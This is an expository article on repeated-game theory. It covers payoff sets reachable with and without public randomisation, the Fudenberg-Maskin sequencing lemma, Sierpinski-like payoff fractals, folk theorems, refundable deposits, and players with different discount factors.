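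### Games with a last round

When each of a game's T rounds has weight 1/T, a longer game need not have a larger achievable set. In the game with A and B, players get (1/2, 1/2) over two rounds by both choosing A in one round and both choosing B in the other. They cannot get it over three rounds, because their average payoffs add up to 1 only if they match in every round with certainty. That rules out separate randomisation, and three rounds of matching give player 1 an average of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The payoffs (1/3, 2/3) are reachable in three rounds but not in two, so neither achievable set contains the other.

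Players can repeat a two-round plan in a game with any even number of rounds, so doubling the length of a game never removes a payoff. As T grows, the achievable set gets arbitrarily close to the hull, but in this game it never equals the hull, because only T+1 points on the long edge are reachable.

Sorin notes that in two-player games with two actions each, either one round is enough to reach the whole hull or no finite number of rounds is. The running example is of the second kind because of its long edge. With more actions, there are cases in between. In one of Sorin's examples, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column:

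| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |

The hull is a rectangle three units wide and one unit high. The players cannot get (3/2, 1) in a single round, because player 2 gets 1 for certain only if player 1 always plays the same row, and player 1 then gets at most 1 from the top row or at least 2 from the bottom row. But in one round they can reach every point in the left third of the rectangle using only the first two columns, and every point in the right third using only the last two. Over two rounds they can average a point from each, which fills the middle third. For example, Top with column 2 followed by Bottom with column 3 gives (3/2, 1). Sorin proves that if the players can achieve the whole hull in some number of rounds, they can also achieve it in any larger number.

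Sorin also remarks that giving one player a duplicate of an action can enlarge the achievable set, although it changes nothing in a single round. Suppose player 1 in the game with A and B has two copies of A, called A₁ and A₂. In the first of three rounds, player 2 chooses A and player 1 tosses a private coin to choose between A₁ and A₂. The payoffs are (1, 0) either way. Both choose B in the second round. In the third, both choose A if player 1 chose A₁ in the first round, and B otherwise. Player 1's first choice therefore serves as a public coin toss. Each player expects a total of 3/2, or 1/2 per round, which they could not both get in three rounds without the duplicate. This only works if player 1 can be trusted to follow the coin, since player 1 would rather choose A₁ every time.

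### A fixed sequence that hits the target exactly

A fixed sequence of joint actions avoids this problem of trust, because any departure from it is visible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, showed that sufficiently patient players can reach any point in the hull exactly with such a sequence. They needed exact payoffs because some of their equilibria require a player to be indifferent between several actions.

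Their first lemma, which they credit to Sorin, covers games with m joint actions and a discount factor above 1−1/m. In these games, every point of the hull is the discounted average of some fixed sequence of joint actions. They give an algorithm for finding the sequence. The players first write the target as a weighted average of joint-action values, with weight λ(a) on joint action a. In each round they then choose the joint action with the most unused weight, which is λ(a) minus the discounted weight of the rounds in which they have already chosen a.

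The similar rule for the long-run average can let a joint action slightly exceed its target share, because the excess shrinks to zero as more rounds pass. Under discounting, an excess would be permanent, so the players must never choose a joint action whose remaining weight is less than the current round's weight.

Fudenberg and Maskin leave the proof that the remaining weights never become negative to a 1988 working paper, but it is short. Before round t, the m remaining weights add up to δᵗ⁻¹, the total weight of round t and all later rounds, so the largest is at least δᵗ⁻¹/m. Round t subtracts (1−δ)δᵗ⁻¹ from the largest weight, which leaves it nonnegative if 1−δ is at most 1/m. After round t, the remaining weights add up to δᵗ. Since this sum tends to zero, so does each weight, and each joint action receives exactly its intended weight. The argument also works when δ equals 1−1/m.

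The running example has four joint actions, so the lemma as stated requires a δ above 3/4. But only joint actions with positive weight count towards m, and the lottery that reaches (0.8, 0.8) without (C,C) uses three, with weights 30/73 on (C,D), 85/219 on (D,C) and 44/219 on (D,D). With δ = 0.7, the algorithm starts as follows:

| Round | Weight of round | Left for (C,D) | Left for (D,C) | Left for (D,D) | Choice |
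|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.411 | 0.388 | 0.201 | (C,D) |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.111 | 0.388 | 0.201 | (D,C) |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.111 | 0.178 | 0.201 | (D,D) |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.178 | 0.054 | (D,C) |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.054 | (C,D) |
| 6 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.075 | 0.054 | (D,C) |

After six rounds, player 1 has collected 0.735 of the 0.8 and player 2 has collected 0.714. The later rounds, with a combined weight of 0.118, supply exactly the rest. The sequence continues with (D,D), (C,D) and (D,C).

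With δ = 0.6, the algorithm fails in round 8 for the same target. That round has a weight of 0.0112, but only 0.0110 is left for (C,D), 0.0099 for (D,C) and 0.0071 for (D,D). The players might still reach the target by playing these three joint actions in another order, for example by choosing (D,C) instead of (D,D) in round 3.

In games with many joint actions, the bound 1−1/m is close to 1. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so δ would have to be above 0.999. By Carathéodory's theorem, however, n players can reach any point in the hull with at most n+1 joint actions. Dasgupta and Ghosh use this to lower the bound to 1−1/(n+1), or to 1−1/L if the hull has L corners and L is smaller than n+1. Ten players then need a δ of 10/11, or about 0.91, and two players need 2/3. These values are only slightly higher than the 0.9 and 1/2 that Sorin's theorem requires when players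 can randomise.

No threshold for δ below 2/3 works for all two-player games. In the game with A and B, the payoff (1/3, 1/3) requires a weight of exactly 1/3 on each of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If δ is below 2/3, the first round has a weight of more than 1/3, so whatever the players do in that round gets too much weight.

A fixed sequence also depends on δ, whereas a stationary lottery has the same expected payoff for every δ. The plan of playing (C,D) once and then (D,C) for ever gives (0.95, 0.9) when δ is 1/2, but (1.63, 0.18) when δ is 0.9. Players with δ = 0.9 who want the midpoint should start with

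CD, DC, DC, CD, DC, CD, CD, DC.

After the first round, they play (D,C) twice in a row to make up for that round's extra weight. The players must therefore know the exact discount factor and agree on it, which is a strong assumption according to *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025). If they do, they don't need a signal. In 2026, Salizzoni and colleagues used the lemma to do without a signal in their work on cooperation in finitely repeated games.

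### Payoff sets with holes

If the players are too impatient for the lemma, fixed sequences reach only part of the hull, and that part can have an intricate shape. Call it F. Every sequence begins with some joint action a, which contributes (1−δ) g(a). The rest of the sequence is itself a sequence of joint actions, so its discounted average is also a point in F. Therefore

F = ∪ₐ [(1−δ) g(a) + δF],

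where the union is over all joint actions. This means that F consists of copies of itself, one for each joint action, each shrunk by the factor δ towards that joint action's value. Salonen and Vartiainen describe it as a fractal whose self-similar parts may overlap.

With three joint actions whose values are the corners of a triangle, and δ = 1/2, F is the Sierpinski triangle. This is the set left after dividing the triangle into four equal smaller triangles, removing the middle one, and repeating the process forever on the other three. Points inside the middle triangle are unreachable because they need a weight of less than 1/2 on every corner, and the first round alone puts a weight of 1/2 on one corner.

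In the game with A and B, one can describe F by writing the payoffs in binary. At δ = 1/2 the rounds have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, so the digits of each player's payoff show the rounds in which that player gets 1. The players can reach a pair of payoffs if the two numbers can be written with no 1 in the same place. They can reach (1/3, 2/3) by taking turns, because 1/3 is 0.010101… and 2/3 is 0.101010…. They can't reach (1/3, 1/3) this way, because both would need to win the even rounds. Players who randomise separately can reach (1/3, 1/3) with the same δ, as in the plan above.

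In *Equilibrium Paths in Discounted Supergames*, Berg and Kitti (2012) construct a "Sierpinski game" whose equilibrium payoffs form this triangle. Each player has three actions. Three of the nine joint actions are Nash equilibria of the stage game, with values (0.27, 1), (1, 0.27) and (0, 0), and the other six give both players −1. No player gains by departing from a Nash equilibrium, so any sequence of the three is an equilibrium of the repeated game. When δ is 1/2, the payoffs of these sequences form a Sierpinski triangle.

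Berg and Kitti use the Hausdorff dimension to measure how densely such a set fills the plane. If a set consists of k non-overlapping copies of itself, each scaled by δ, its dimension is the number s for which k·δˢ = 1. A square consists of four half-size copies of itself, so its dimension is 2. The Sierpinski triangle consists of three, so its dimension is log 3/log 2, or about 1.585. As δ rises, the payoffs spread out and the holes close, even if the players use the same sequences. Berg and Kitti give this as one reason patient players can reach so many payoffs in equilibrium.

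Mathematicians have studied the same equation outside game theory. In *Golden Gaskets*, Broomhead, Montaldi and Sidorov consider a triangle and three smaller copies of it for δ between 1/2 and 2/3, where the copies overlap but do not yet cover the whole triangle. The central hole contains the points whose weights on all three corners are below 1−δ. Because the weights add up to one, the hole disappears once δ reaches 2/3, in agreement with Carathéodory's theorem and the algorithm. With n players and a hull with n+1 corners, the threshold is n/(n+1). The central hole covers 25 percent of the triangle at δ = 1/2 and 4 percent at δ = 0.6.

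They prove that for every δ between 1/2 and 2/3, F has infinitely many holes, because shrinking the central hole towards a corner always produces another one. F has no area if δ is below 1/√3 (about 0.577), because F consists of three copies of itself, each with δ² times its area. Its area is therefore at most 3δ² times itself, and 3δ² is below one. F also has no area when δ is the inverse of the golden ratio (about 0.618), although its dimension is 1.93. From about 0.648 upwards, F contains solid regions.

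Joint actions that add nothing to the hull can help to close the holes. In the running example, players with a public signal never need mutual cooperation, but without a signal it gives them a fourth way to start. For δ of at least 1/2, the points in the central hole have a weight of at least 2δ−1 on each corner. Playing (C,C) in the first round uses up (1−δ)·30/73 of the weight on (C,D), and less of the others. So (C,C) is a possible start for every point in the hole if

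2δ − 1 ≥ (1−δ)·30/73,

which means that δ is at least 103/176, or about 0.585. Every target then has a first joint action that leaves the next target inside the hull, so the players can continue for ever and reach the whole hull. With a δ just below this, they cannot reach some points near one tip of the hole.

In some games, an even lower discount factor is enough. Berg and Kitti also study a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Osborne's first version. When a player cooperates instead of defecting, they lose 1 and the other player gains 3, whatever the other does, so payoffs depend only on the total discounted weight of the rounds in which each player cooperates. With δ = 1/2, each player can give their own cooperation any weight between 0 and 1, independently of the other player, by cooperating in the rounds where the weight's binary digit is 1. Fixed sequences therefore reach the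 whole hull whenever δ ≥ 1/2.

In the same game with the same δ, Berg and Kitti find that the set of pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs has dimension zero. At δ = 0.58 they estimate a dimension of 1.37. The gaps are due entirely to incentives, since players willing to follow the sequence could reach every point in the hull. Berg and Kitti (2014), in *Fractal geometry of equilibrium payoffs in discounted supergames*, analyse such sets further.

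Gaps due to incentives can remain even when players are very patient. In *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010), Yamamoto gives an example in which the set of equilibrium payoffs without a public signal is not convex, however large δ is. In the same example, the set of pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs can also lose points when δ rises. With a public signal, the set of equilibrium payoffs is convex and never loses points as δ rises.

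## Which points of the hull players have an incentive to sustain

The folk theorems identify the points of the hull that players can still reach when they are free to abandon a plan. If the players are patient, these are the points that give everyone at least their security level. The name comes from the basic version, which game theorists knew in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

### Cutting the hull at the security levels

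A player's security level is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to, which is 0.3 for each player in the example game. No equilibrium gives a player less than their security level, because in each round the player could respond as well as possible to what the others are about to do. Equilibrium payoffs must also lie in the hull, because no strategy gives payoffs outside it. In the example game, they therefore lie in the smaller triangle where both players get at least 0.3. Its corners are (0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 1.588) and (1.517, 0.3), and it has about 72 percent of the original triangle's area. The payoffs of (C,D) and (D,C) are outside it, but the players can still use these joint actions as parts of a plan.

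### How patient the players must be

The players can protect any plan in the example game by threatening to both play D forever if either departs from it. No threat is harsher, because (D,D) holds both players to their security levels.

Suppose the plan is (C,C) in every round. A player who defects gets 1.8 once and 0.3 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good if

0.8 ≥ (1−δ)·1.8 + δ·0.3,

which means δ ≥ 2/3. Salizzoni and colleagues state the general condition with payoffs rescaled so that mutual defection gives 0 and defecting alone gives 1. If mutual cooperation then gives r, steady cooperation requires r to be at least 1−δ. In the example game r is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

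Now suppose the players alternate between (C,D) and (D,C). Player 2 is tempted only in the (D,C) rounds, where the plan gives 0 now, 1.8 in the next round, then 0 again, and so on. Defecting gives 0.3 now and 0.3 in every later round. Player 2 therefore follows the plan if

1.8δ/(1+δ) ≥ 0.3,

which means δ ≥ 0.2. Player 1 is tempted in the (C,D) rounds and follows the plan if (0.1 + 1.8δ)/(1+δ) ≥ 0.3, or δ ≥ 2/15. In the other rounds each player is already defecting against a cooperator and has nothing to gain by changing. Alternation therefore holds from δ = 0.2. It needs much less patience than mutual cooperation because a player whose turn it is to cooperate faces a defector, and would gain only 0.2 or 0.3 by defecting too. A player who defects from (C,C) gains 1.

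Players with a public signal can use a stationary lottery instead, which requires a different amount of patience:

| Plan | Payoffs | Player 1 needs δ of at least | Player 2 needs δ of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C,C) in every round | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Lottery for (0.8, 0.8) that never picks (C,C) | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.286 | 0.375 |
| One shared coin per round, (C,D) or (D,C) | 0.95, 0.9 | 0.235 | 0.333 |
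| Alternating (C,D) and (D,C) | depend on δ | 0.133 | 0.2 |

A lottery is hardest to sustain just after an unfavourable draw. If the coin selects (D,C), player 2 gets 0 now and expects 0.9 per round afterwards, so player 2 will comply only if 0.9δ is at least 0.3. The lottery that avoids mutual cooperation gives the same expected payoffs as (C,C), and players with δ = 0.5 can sustain the lottery but not (C,C). Alternation requires less patience than the coin because player 2 is sure of getting 1.8 in the next round, whereas the coin may select (D,C) again.

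### Threats that players would carry out

In the example game the threat is credible because (D,D) is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so nobody gains by abandoning the punishment. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) extends this argument to other games. If a point of the hull gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by threatening to play that equilibrium forever. Their strategies form a perfect equilibrium, meaning that they remain an equilibrium after every history, including those with deviations. In the example game, Friedman's theorem covers every point of the hull that gives both players more than 0.3.

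Friedman's theorem covers less in other games. Aumann's *War and Peace* (2005) describes a game in which Rowena divides a sum either evenly, which gives both players 10, or greedily, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. Colin either acquiesces or punishes, and punishing leaves both with nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is a greedy division that Colin accepts. Rowena earns more in that equilibrium than at (10, 10), so the threat of returning to it does not deter her, and Friedman's theorem does not cover (10, 10). Yet (10, 10) is above both players' security levels, which are 0 for Rowena and 1 for Colin.

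Colin can instead threaten to punish forever. Rowena then chooses between getting 10 in every round and getting 100 once, and divides evenly if δ is at least 0.9. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but Colin would lose 1 in every round by carrying out the threat.

Aumann and Shapley (1994), in *Long-Term Competition*, and Ariel Rubinstein showed independently in the 1970s that when players care about long-run averages, every point of the hull that gives everyone at least their security level is a perfect equilibrium payoff. The players punish a deviator only until the gain from deviating is gone, and then return to the plan. Anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target. A finite punishment does not change a long-run average, so the punishers lose nothing by carrying it out.

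Long-run averages also ignore any finite stretch of play, a weakness Rubinstein (1979) pointed out in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*. Under the overtaking criterion, a player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if the first stream's running total eventually stays ahead by some fixed amount, so a single lost payoff matters. Rubinstein proved that players can still sustain a constant plan in a perfect equilibrium if it gives each of them strictly more than their security level.

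*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the perfect folk theorem to discounting. Discounting gives distant rounds little weight, so lengthening a punishment may not make it much harsher. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, each threat in the chain of threats that enforces punishment has to be longer than the one before, and no discount factor below 1 may be high enough to sustain the whole chain.

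Their solution for two players is to punish both. After any deviation, each player uses the strategy that holds the other to their security level for N rounds, and then they return to the plan. A deviation during the punishment restarts the count. In Aumann's game, this means that Rowena divides greedily while Colin punishes, so both get 0. With δ = 0.95, N = 13 is enough. If Rowena departs from the plan, she gets

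(1−δ)·100 + δ¹⁴·10 ≈ 5 + 4.88 = 9.88,

which is less than 10. In the first round of punishment, Colin's payoff from continuing is δ¹³·10, or about 5.13. Acquiescing would give him 1 immediately but restart the count, for about 0.05 + 0.95 × 5.13 = 4.93. So he punishes.

With three or more players, the result can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose one of two actions, and all get 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Each player's security level is 0, because the other two can choose different actions. But every perfect equilibrium gives each player at least 1/4, however patient the players are. In any round, there is an action that at least two players each choose with probability 1/2 or more. The third player can choose it too and get at least 1/4 in expectation. Let a be the lowest payoff of any perfect equilibrium. This deviation gives at least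 (1−δ)/4 + δa, so a ≥ (1−δ)/4 + δa, which means a ≥ 1/4.

The players in this game always get the same payoff, so they cannot reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator too. Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases by requiring that the part of the hull above the security levels has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players it must be three-dimensional, but in the counterexample it is a line segment. Under this condition, the other players hold a deviator to the deviator's security level for some rounds, and then everyone moves to a point that gives each punisher a little extra. Any player who fails to punish is treated as the next deviator and loses that extra. Two-player games do not need the condition.

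These theorems apply to players who are patient enough. For some games, *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990) shows how to compute a discount factor above which the Nash and perfect equilibrium payoffs are exactly the same. Above it, requiring threats to be credible rules out no Nash equilibrium payoffs, even when δ is less than 1.

### Keeping the payoff still to come acceptable

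Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 proofs let the players use a public signal. With a stationary lottery, the expected payoff from the next round onwards is the target, whatever the players have drawn so far. Without a signal, they can play a fixed sequence of joint actions that gives exactly the target payoff, but the later part of the sequence may give a player less than their security level.

This happens when δ is 1/2 and the players reach (0.95, 0.9) by playing (C,D) once and (D,C) in every later round. From the second round on, player 2 gets 0 per round and would rather play D. Playing (D,C) once and (C,D) from then on also gives (0.95, 0.9), but leaves player 1 with 0.1 per round after the first. No other sequence gives this point, because the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1/2 in only these two ways. So players with δ = 1/2 can sustain the midpoint with a shared coin but not with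 a fixed sequence.

More patience does not make a badly ordered plan sustainable. With δ = 0.99, playing (C,D) for 69 rounds and (D,C) from then on gives payoffs of almost exactly (0.95, 0.9), but player 2 will defect in round 70. Player 1 can foresee this and has no reason to cooperate in the first 69 rounds.

This problem does not arise under the long-run average, because removing the first rounds of a sequence leaves its average unchanged. A plan that is acceptable at the start therefore stays acceptable. Sorin uses this observation as a step in proving the folk theorem.

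Fudenberg and Maskin solved the problem for discounted games in 1991 with their Lemma 2. Suppose a point v in the hull gives every player more than their security level, and choose a small tolerance ε. If δ is high enough, some fixed sequence of joint actions has a discounted average payoff of exactly v, and the average payoff from every date onward is within ε of v. If ε is also smaller than the gap between each player's payoff at v and their security level, every player's average payoff from any date onward stays above that level.

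The proof applies the earlier algorithm, which always plays the joint action with the most unused weight, to whole cycles of play. It first surrounds v with a small polygon whose corners are averages of joint-action values with rational weights. The players can approximate each corner with a short cycle of joint actions, the same method that works for the long-run average. The algorithm then orders the cycles so that the total is exactly v. Every cycle is worth about v, so any sequence of cycles is too, and if δ is high, a partly finished cycle has too little weight to matter.

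In the example game with δ = 0.9, the two cycles for the midpoint are (C,D) then (D,C), and the reverse. Their discounted averages are about (0.905, 0.947) and (0.995, 0.853), and the midpoint lies halfway between them. The algorithm's ordering of the cycles begins with the eight rounds already listed for this target. At every date, the payoff still to come is between about 0.86 and 1.04 for player 1 and between 0.8 and 1 for player 2. Both are far above 0.3, so the threat of (D,D) is enough to keep both players on the plan.

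### Why punishers need exact payoffs

In some games, players can hold a deviator to the security level only by randomising. Suppose player 1 guesses which of two actions, H or T, player 2 will choose, and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If player 2 always chooses the same action, player 1 can get 1 by guessing it. If player 2 chooses by flipping a fair coin, player 1 gets 1/2 on average, whatever the guess.

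Now suppose that player 2 earns 0.1 more from H than from T. Player 1 sees the action but not the coin, so player 2 could always choose H and claim to have tossed heads. Player 2 will follow the coin only if later play makes up exactly for the 0.1 lost with each T. If δ is 0.9, for example, a bonus of 1/9 in the round after T does this, since 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. With a slightly smaller bonus player 2 always chooses H, and with a slightly larger one always T, so in both cases player 1 soon guesses right every time.

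The players provide such bonuses by moving to a slightly different point of the hull after the punishment. They must reach that point exactly. An approximate folk theorem for the payoffs after the punishment would not be enough to prove even an approximate folk theorem for the whole game. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledged in 1991 that their earlier paper had been misleading on this.

Lemma 2 also has to provide one threshold for δ that works for all targets at least ε above the security levels, because the right bonus depends on δ. If each target had its own threshold, the players might need a higher δ to reach the point that gives the bonus. Raising δ would change the bonus, and therefore the point, which might require a higher δ again, and so on. The proof covers the set of targets with finitely many small regions and uses the highest of their thresholds for every target.

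### Plans that work for every high discount factor

Setting the bonuses exactly requires knowing δ exactly. With δ = 0.95, the bonus of 1/9 is worth about 0.106, and player 2 stops tossing the coin. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* therefore studies which payoffs players can sustain with strategies that form an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold.

In such an equilibrium, a player who randomises must get the same payoff in the current round from each action used. To see why, write the difference between the total payoffs of two such actions as a series,

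d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …,

where d₀ is the difference in the current round. The player must be indifferent for a whole range of discount factors, so the series is zero throughout that range. A power series can do this only if all its terms are zero, so d₀ is zero.

This rules out some punishments and raises the security levels. In one of the paper's examples, player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 with an unrestricted lottery, to 3/4 with a lottery between actions that are equally good for player 2 in the current round, and to 1 without randomising. Under a dimension condition similar to the earlier one, the paper proves a folk theorem with security levels based on the second kind of lottery. Every point of the hull that gives each player strictly more than their security level is the payoff of such an equilibrium if δ is high enough.

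The proof uses fixed sequences whose continuation payoffs stay close to the target. By a lemma, if a sequence's continuation payoffs lie between two bounds at every date for one discount factor, they also do for every higher one. This holds because a more patient player's continuation payoff is a weighted average of the less patient player's continuation payoffs at the current and later dates. In the example game, the sequence for δ = 0.9 no longer gives exactly (0.95, 0.9) when δ is 0.97, but player 2 still expects between 0.8 and 1 at every date. The players therefore need not know δ exactly to keep following the plan. Since punishing with (D,D) involves no randomness, the security levels stay at 0.3.

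The requirement is much stricter if players cannot see each other's actions. The paper proves that when each player receives only a private, noisy signal, and the signals are independent given the actions, the only such equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection in every round.

### Games with a known last round

When players know which round is last, the set of equilibrium payoffs can shrink to a single point of the hull. If the example game lasts four rounds, nobody can punish a defection in the fourth, so both players defect in it. Play in the third round then has no effect on the fourth, so both defect in the third as well, and the same reasoning applies to the first two.

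Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 paper avoids this conclusion by assuming a small probability that each player has different payoffs. For any point of the hull above the security levels, some form of this uncertainty supports payoffs arbitrarily close to that point in a long enough finite game between two players.

Salizzoni and colleagues use refundable deposits instead. After each round, the players may deposit money with a neutral intermediary, who returns each player's deposits after the last round unless that player was the first to depart from the plan. After any departure, the players switch to the stage-game Nash equilibrium that is worst for whoever departed first.

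Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that both players want to cooperate in all four rounds of the example game. They can deposit 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 after the first three rounds and get 1 back at the end. In the last round, cooperating and recovering the deposits gives 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, the same as defecting and forfeiting them. The two options also tie in rounds 2 and 3. In round 1, cooperating throughout is worth 2.58 in total and defecting 2.53, so the first deposit can be slightly larger, which breaks all the ties in favor of cooperating. Each player's only loss comes from waiting for the money, and it equals about 0.17 in first-round payoffs.

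With three rounds, no deposit scheme would sustain cooperation at this δ. Before making the first deposit, a player has no deposit to lose, and cooperating in all three rounds is worth 2.17, less than the 2.31 from defecting immediately.

To reach other points of the hull, Salizzoni and colleagues take a fixed sequence from Lemma 2 and stop it after T rounds. The lemma ensures that the payoff still to come exceeds the punishment payoff by a fixed margin at every date of the infinite sequence, so the deposits only have to make up for the missing future payoffs near the end. It also ensures that the rounds after T have about the same average payoff as the whole sequence, so cutting them off barely changes the average. If a point gives every player more than their worst Nash equilibrium and the players are patient enough, a long enough game with deposits has a perfect equilibrium with payoffs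 as close to that point as desired. The deposits can be small because their discounted cost stays bounded as the game gets longer, while the total available for the refund grows with the number of rounds.

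## Players who weigh the same rounds differently: payoffs outside the hull, from 1999

The proof that no strategy's payoffs fall outside the hull works by grouping the payoffs of all rounds by joint action. It requires each round to have the same weight for every player, which fails when players have different discount factors. The tenth round has a weight of about 0.001 for a player with δ = 0.5 and 0.039 for a player with δ = 0.9.

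### Separate frequencies for each player

Suppose player i gives round t the weight wᵢₜ, and each player's weights add up to one. The strategies still determine the probability Pₜ(a) of each joint action in each round, but the action frequencies now differ between players:

μᵢ(a) = Σₜ wᵢₜ Pₜ(a).

Player i's payoff is Σ μᵢ(a) gᵢ(a), where gᵢ(a) is player i's stage payoff from a. Each μᵢ is a lottery over joint actions, so each player's payoff lies between that player's lowest and highest payoffs in the table. But μ₁ and μ₂ can differ, so there may be no single lottery that produces both players' payoffs. We therefore know only that the payoff pair lies in the box formed by the two players' ranges. In the example game, the box runs from 0.1 to 1.8 for player 1 and from 0 to 1.8 for player 2. If a game's hull fills its box, as in Sorin's rectangle, different weights can't produce payoffs outside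 the hull.

Stationary joint policies still reach exactly the payoffs in the hull. They give each player the same expected payoff in every round, and averaging a constant with weights that add up to one leaves it unchanged. To get outside the hull, players must change what they do over time.

### Trading early rounds for late ones

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that players with different discount factors can usually do better than the hull by trading payoffs over time. Take the game with A and B again, where matching gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) and payoffs in the hull add up to at most 1. Let δ₁ = 0.5 and δ₂ = 0.9, and suppose the players choose (A,A) for k rounds and (B,B) for ever after:

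| k | Weight of round k for player 1 | Weight of round k for player 2 | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.75, 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.081 | 0.875, 0.729 | 1.604 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0729 | 0.9375, 0.6561 | 1.594 |

The first three rounds matter more to player 1 and all later ones matter more to player 2, so the sum is highest if the players switch after round 3.

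The same reasoning gives the whole frontier. To maximise c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ for positive numbers c₁ and c₂, the players should choose (A,A) in every round t in which

c₁(1−δ₁)δ₁ᵗ⁻¹ > c₂(1−δ₂)δ₂ᵗ⁻¹,

and (B,B) otherwise. The ratio of the left side to the right side shrinks by the factor δ₁/δ₂ in each round, here 5/9, so the players switch at most once. Switching after k rounds gives

u₁ = 1 − δ₁ᵏ and u₂ = δ₂ᵏ.

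From the second equation, k = ln u₂ / ln δ₂. Substituting this into the first gives

u₁ = 1 − u₂ʳ, where r = ln δ₁ / ln δ₂.

For these discount factors, r is about 6.58. The corners of the frontier lie on this curve, one for each whole number k. Players with a public signal can reach payoffs on the straight lines between neighbouring corners by holding a lottery in the round when they switch. If the lottery selects (A,A) in round 3 with about 29 percent probability, each player gets about 0.786, compared with 0.5 in the hull.

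The gain persists when both players become more patient. With δ₁ = 0.936 and δ₂ = 0.99, r is again about 6.58, and switching after 31 rounds gives (0.871, 0.732). The corners lie closer together on the same curve. The gain disappears as the players become equally patient. If r is 2, the best equal payoffs on the curve are about 0.618 each, and if r is 1, the curve is the edge of the hull. With a very large r, the players can get close to the corner (1, 1) of the box. For example, if δ₁ = 0.94 and δ₂ = 0.999, switching after 51 rounds gives about (0.957, 0.950).

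Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that this holds generally. If the hull has as many dimensions as there are players, every point strictly inside the box is achievable for some discount factors. Their plans use no public signal. After an initial phase outside the hull, the payoff still to come can stay close to any chosen point in the hull's interior. Lehrer and Pauzner's plans instead end with one joint action repeated forever.

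Trade also makes the achievable set depend on the length of the game. With a public signal and a common discount factor, the set is the hull for any number of rounds. Chen and Fujishige (2013) proved in *On the feasible payoff set of two-player repeated games with unequal discounting* that with different discount factors the set generically grows as the game gets longer. In the game above, with each player's weights rescaled to add up to one, the highest sum of payoffs is 1 in one round, 1.14 in two, 1.20 in three and 1.46 in ten.

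### What people do in the laboratory

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people make such trades. Their 204 participants played a game in which matching gave one player 6 points and the other 1, and a mismatch gave both nothing. The experimenters created discount factors by ending each player's participation at random, so a player with δ = 0.3 had a 30 percent chance that the next round would still count. Partners could chat before each repeated game but not during it.

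If one player has δ = 0.9 and the other 0.3, the sum of their discounted averages is highest when the impatient player gets the 6 points for the first two rounds and the patient player gets them from then on. Most such pairs made this switch after two or three rounds. Pairs with equal discount factors mostly alternated.

With discount factors of 0.4 and 0.3, the best switch comes after one round. A substantial fraction of pairs made this trade, but alternation was the most common pattern. An argument by Dasgupta and Ghosh suggests that alternation was not wasteful. Suppose the player who wins every odd round has δ(1+δ) < 1, which holds when δ is below about 0.618. If that player lost round 1, they would be worse off than under alternation even if they won every later round. Any fixed sequence that is at least as good for them must therefore also start with their win. The other player must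 then win round 2 for the same reason, and so on. No fixed sequence is better than alternation for one player without being worse for the other, although switching after one round gives a higher sum of payoffs.

### Trades that players would not honour

In the experiment, the impatient player could not gain by breaking the bargain, because refusing to match gave nothing. In other games, the impatient player can gain by breaking it. In the example game, with δ₁ = 0.5 and δ₂ = 0.9, playing (D,C) for three rounds and (C,D) afterwards gives (1.5875, 1.312), far outside the hull. But from round 4 onwards player 1 gets 0.1 per round and could get 0.3 by defecting, so player 2 has no reason to cooperate in the first three rounds.

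More patience does not help, because whenever player 1 has the lower discount factor, player 1's weight on late rounds becomes negligible relative to player 2's. Every efficient plan that gives player 2 anything therefore ends with (C,D) forever. The only other efficient plan is (D,C) forever, which player 2 would refuse, so no efficient plan is an equilibrium in this game. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many trade plans fail in this way even though every player's payoff is acceptable when viewed from the first round.

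Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, calls a plan's payoffs sequentially individually rational if every player expects at least their security level from every date onwards. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that, with two players, the perfect equilibrium payoffs approach exactly the set of such payoffs as both players become very patient while their relative patience stays fixed. Sugaya extended the result to more players who see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions, if the signal reveals enough about who deviated.

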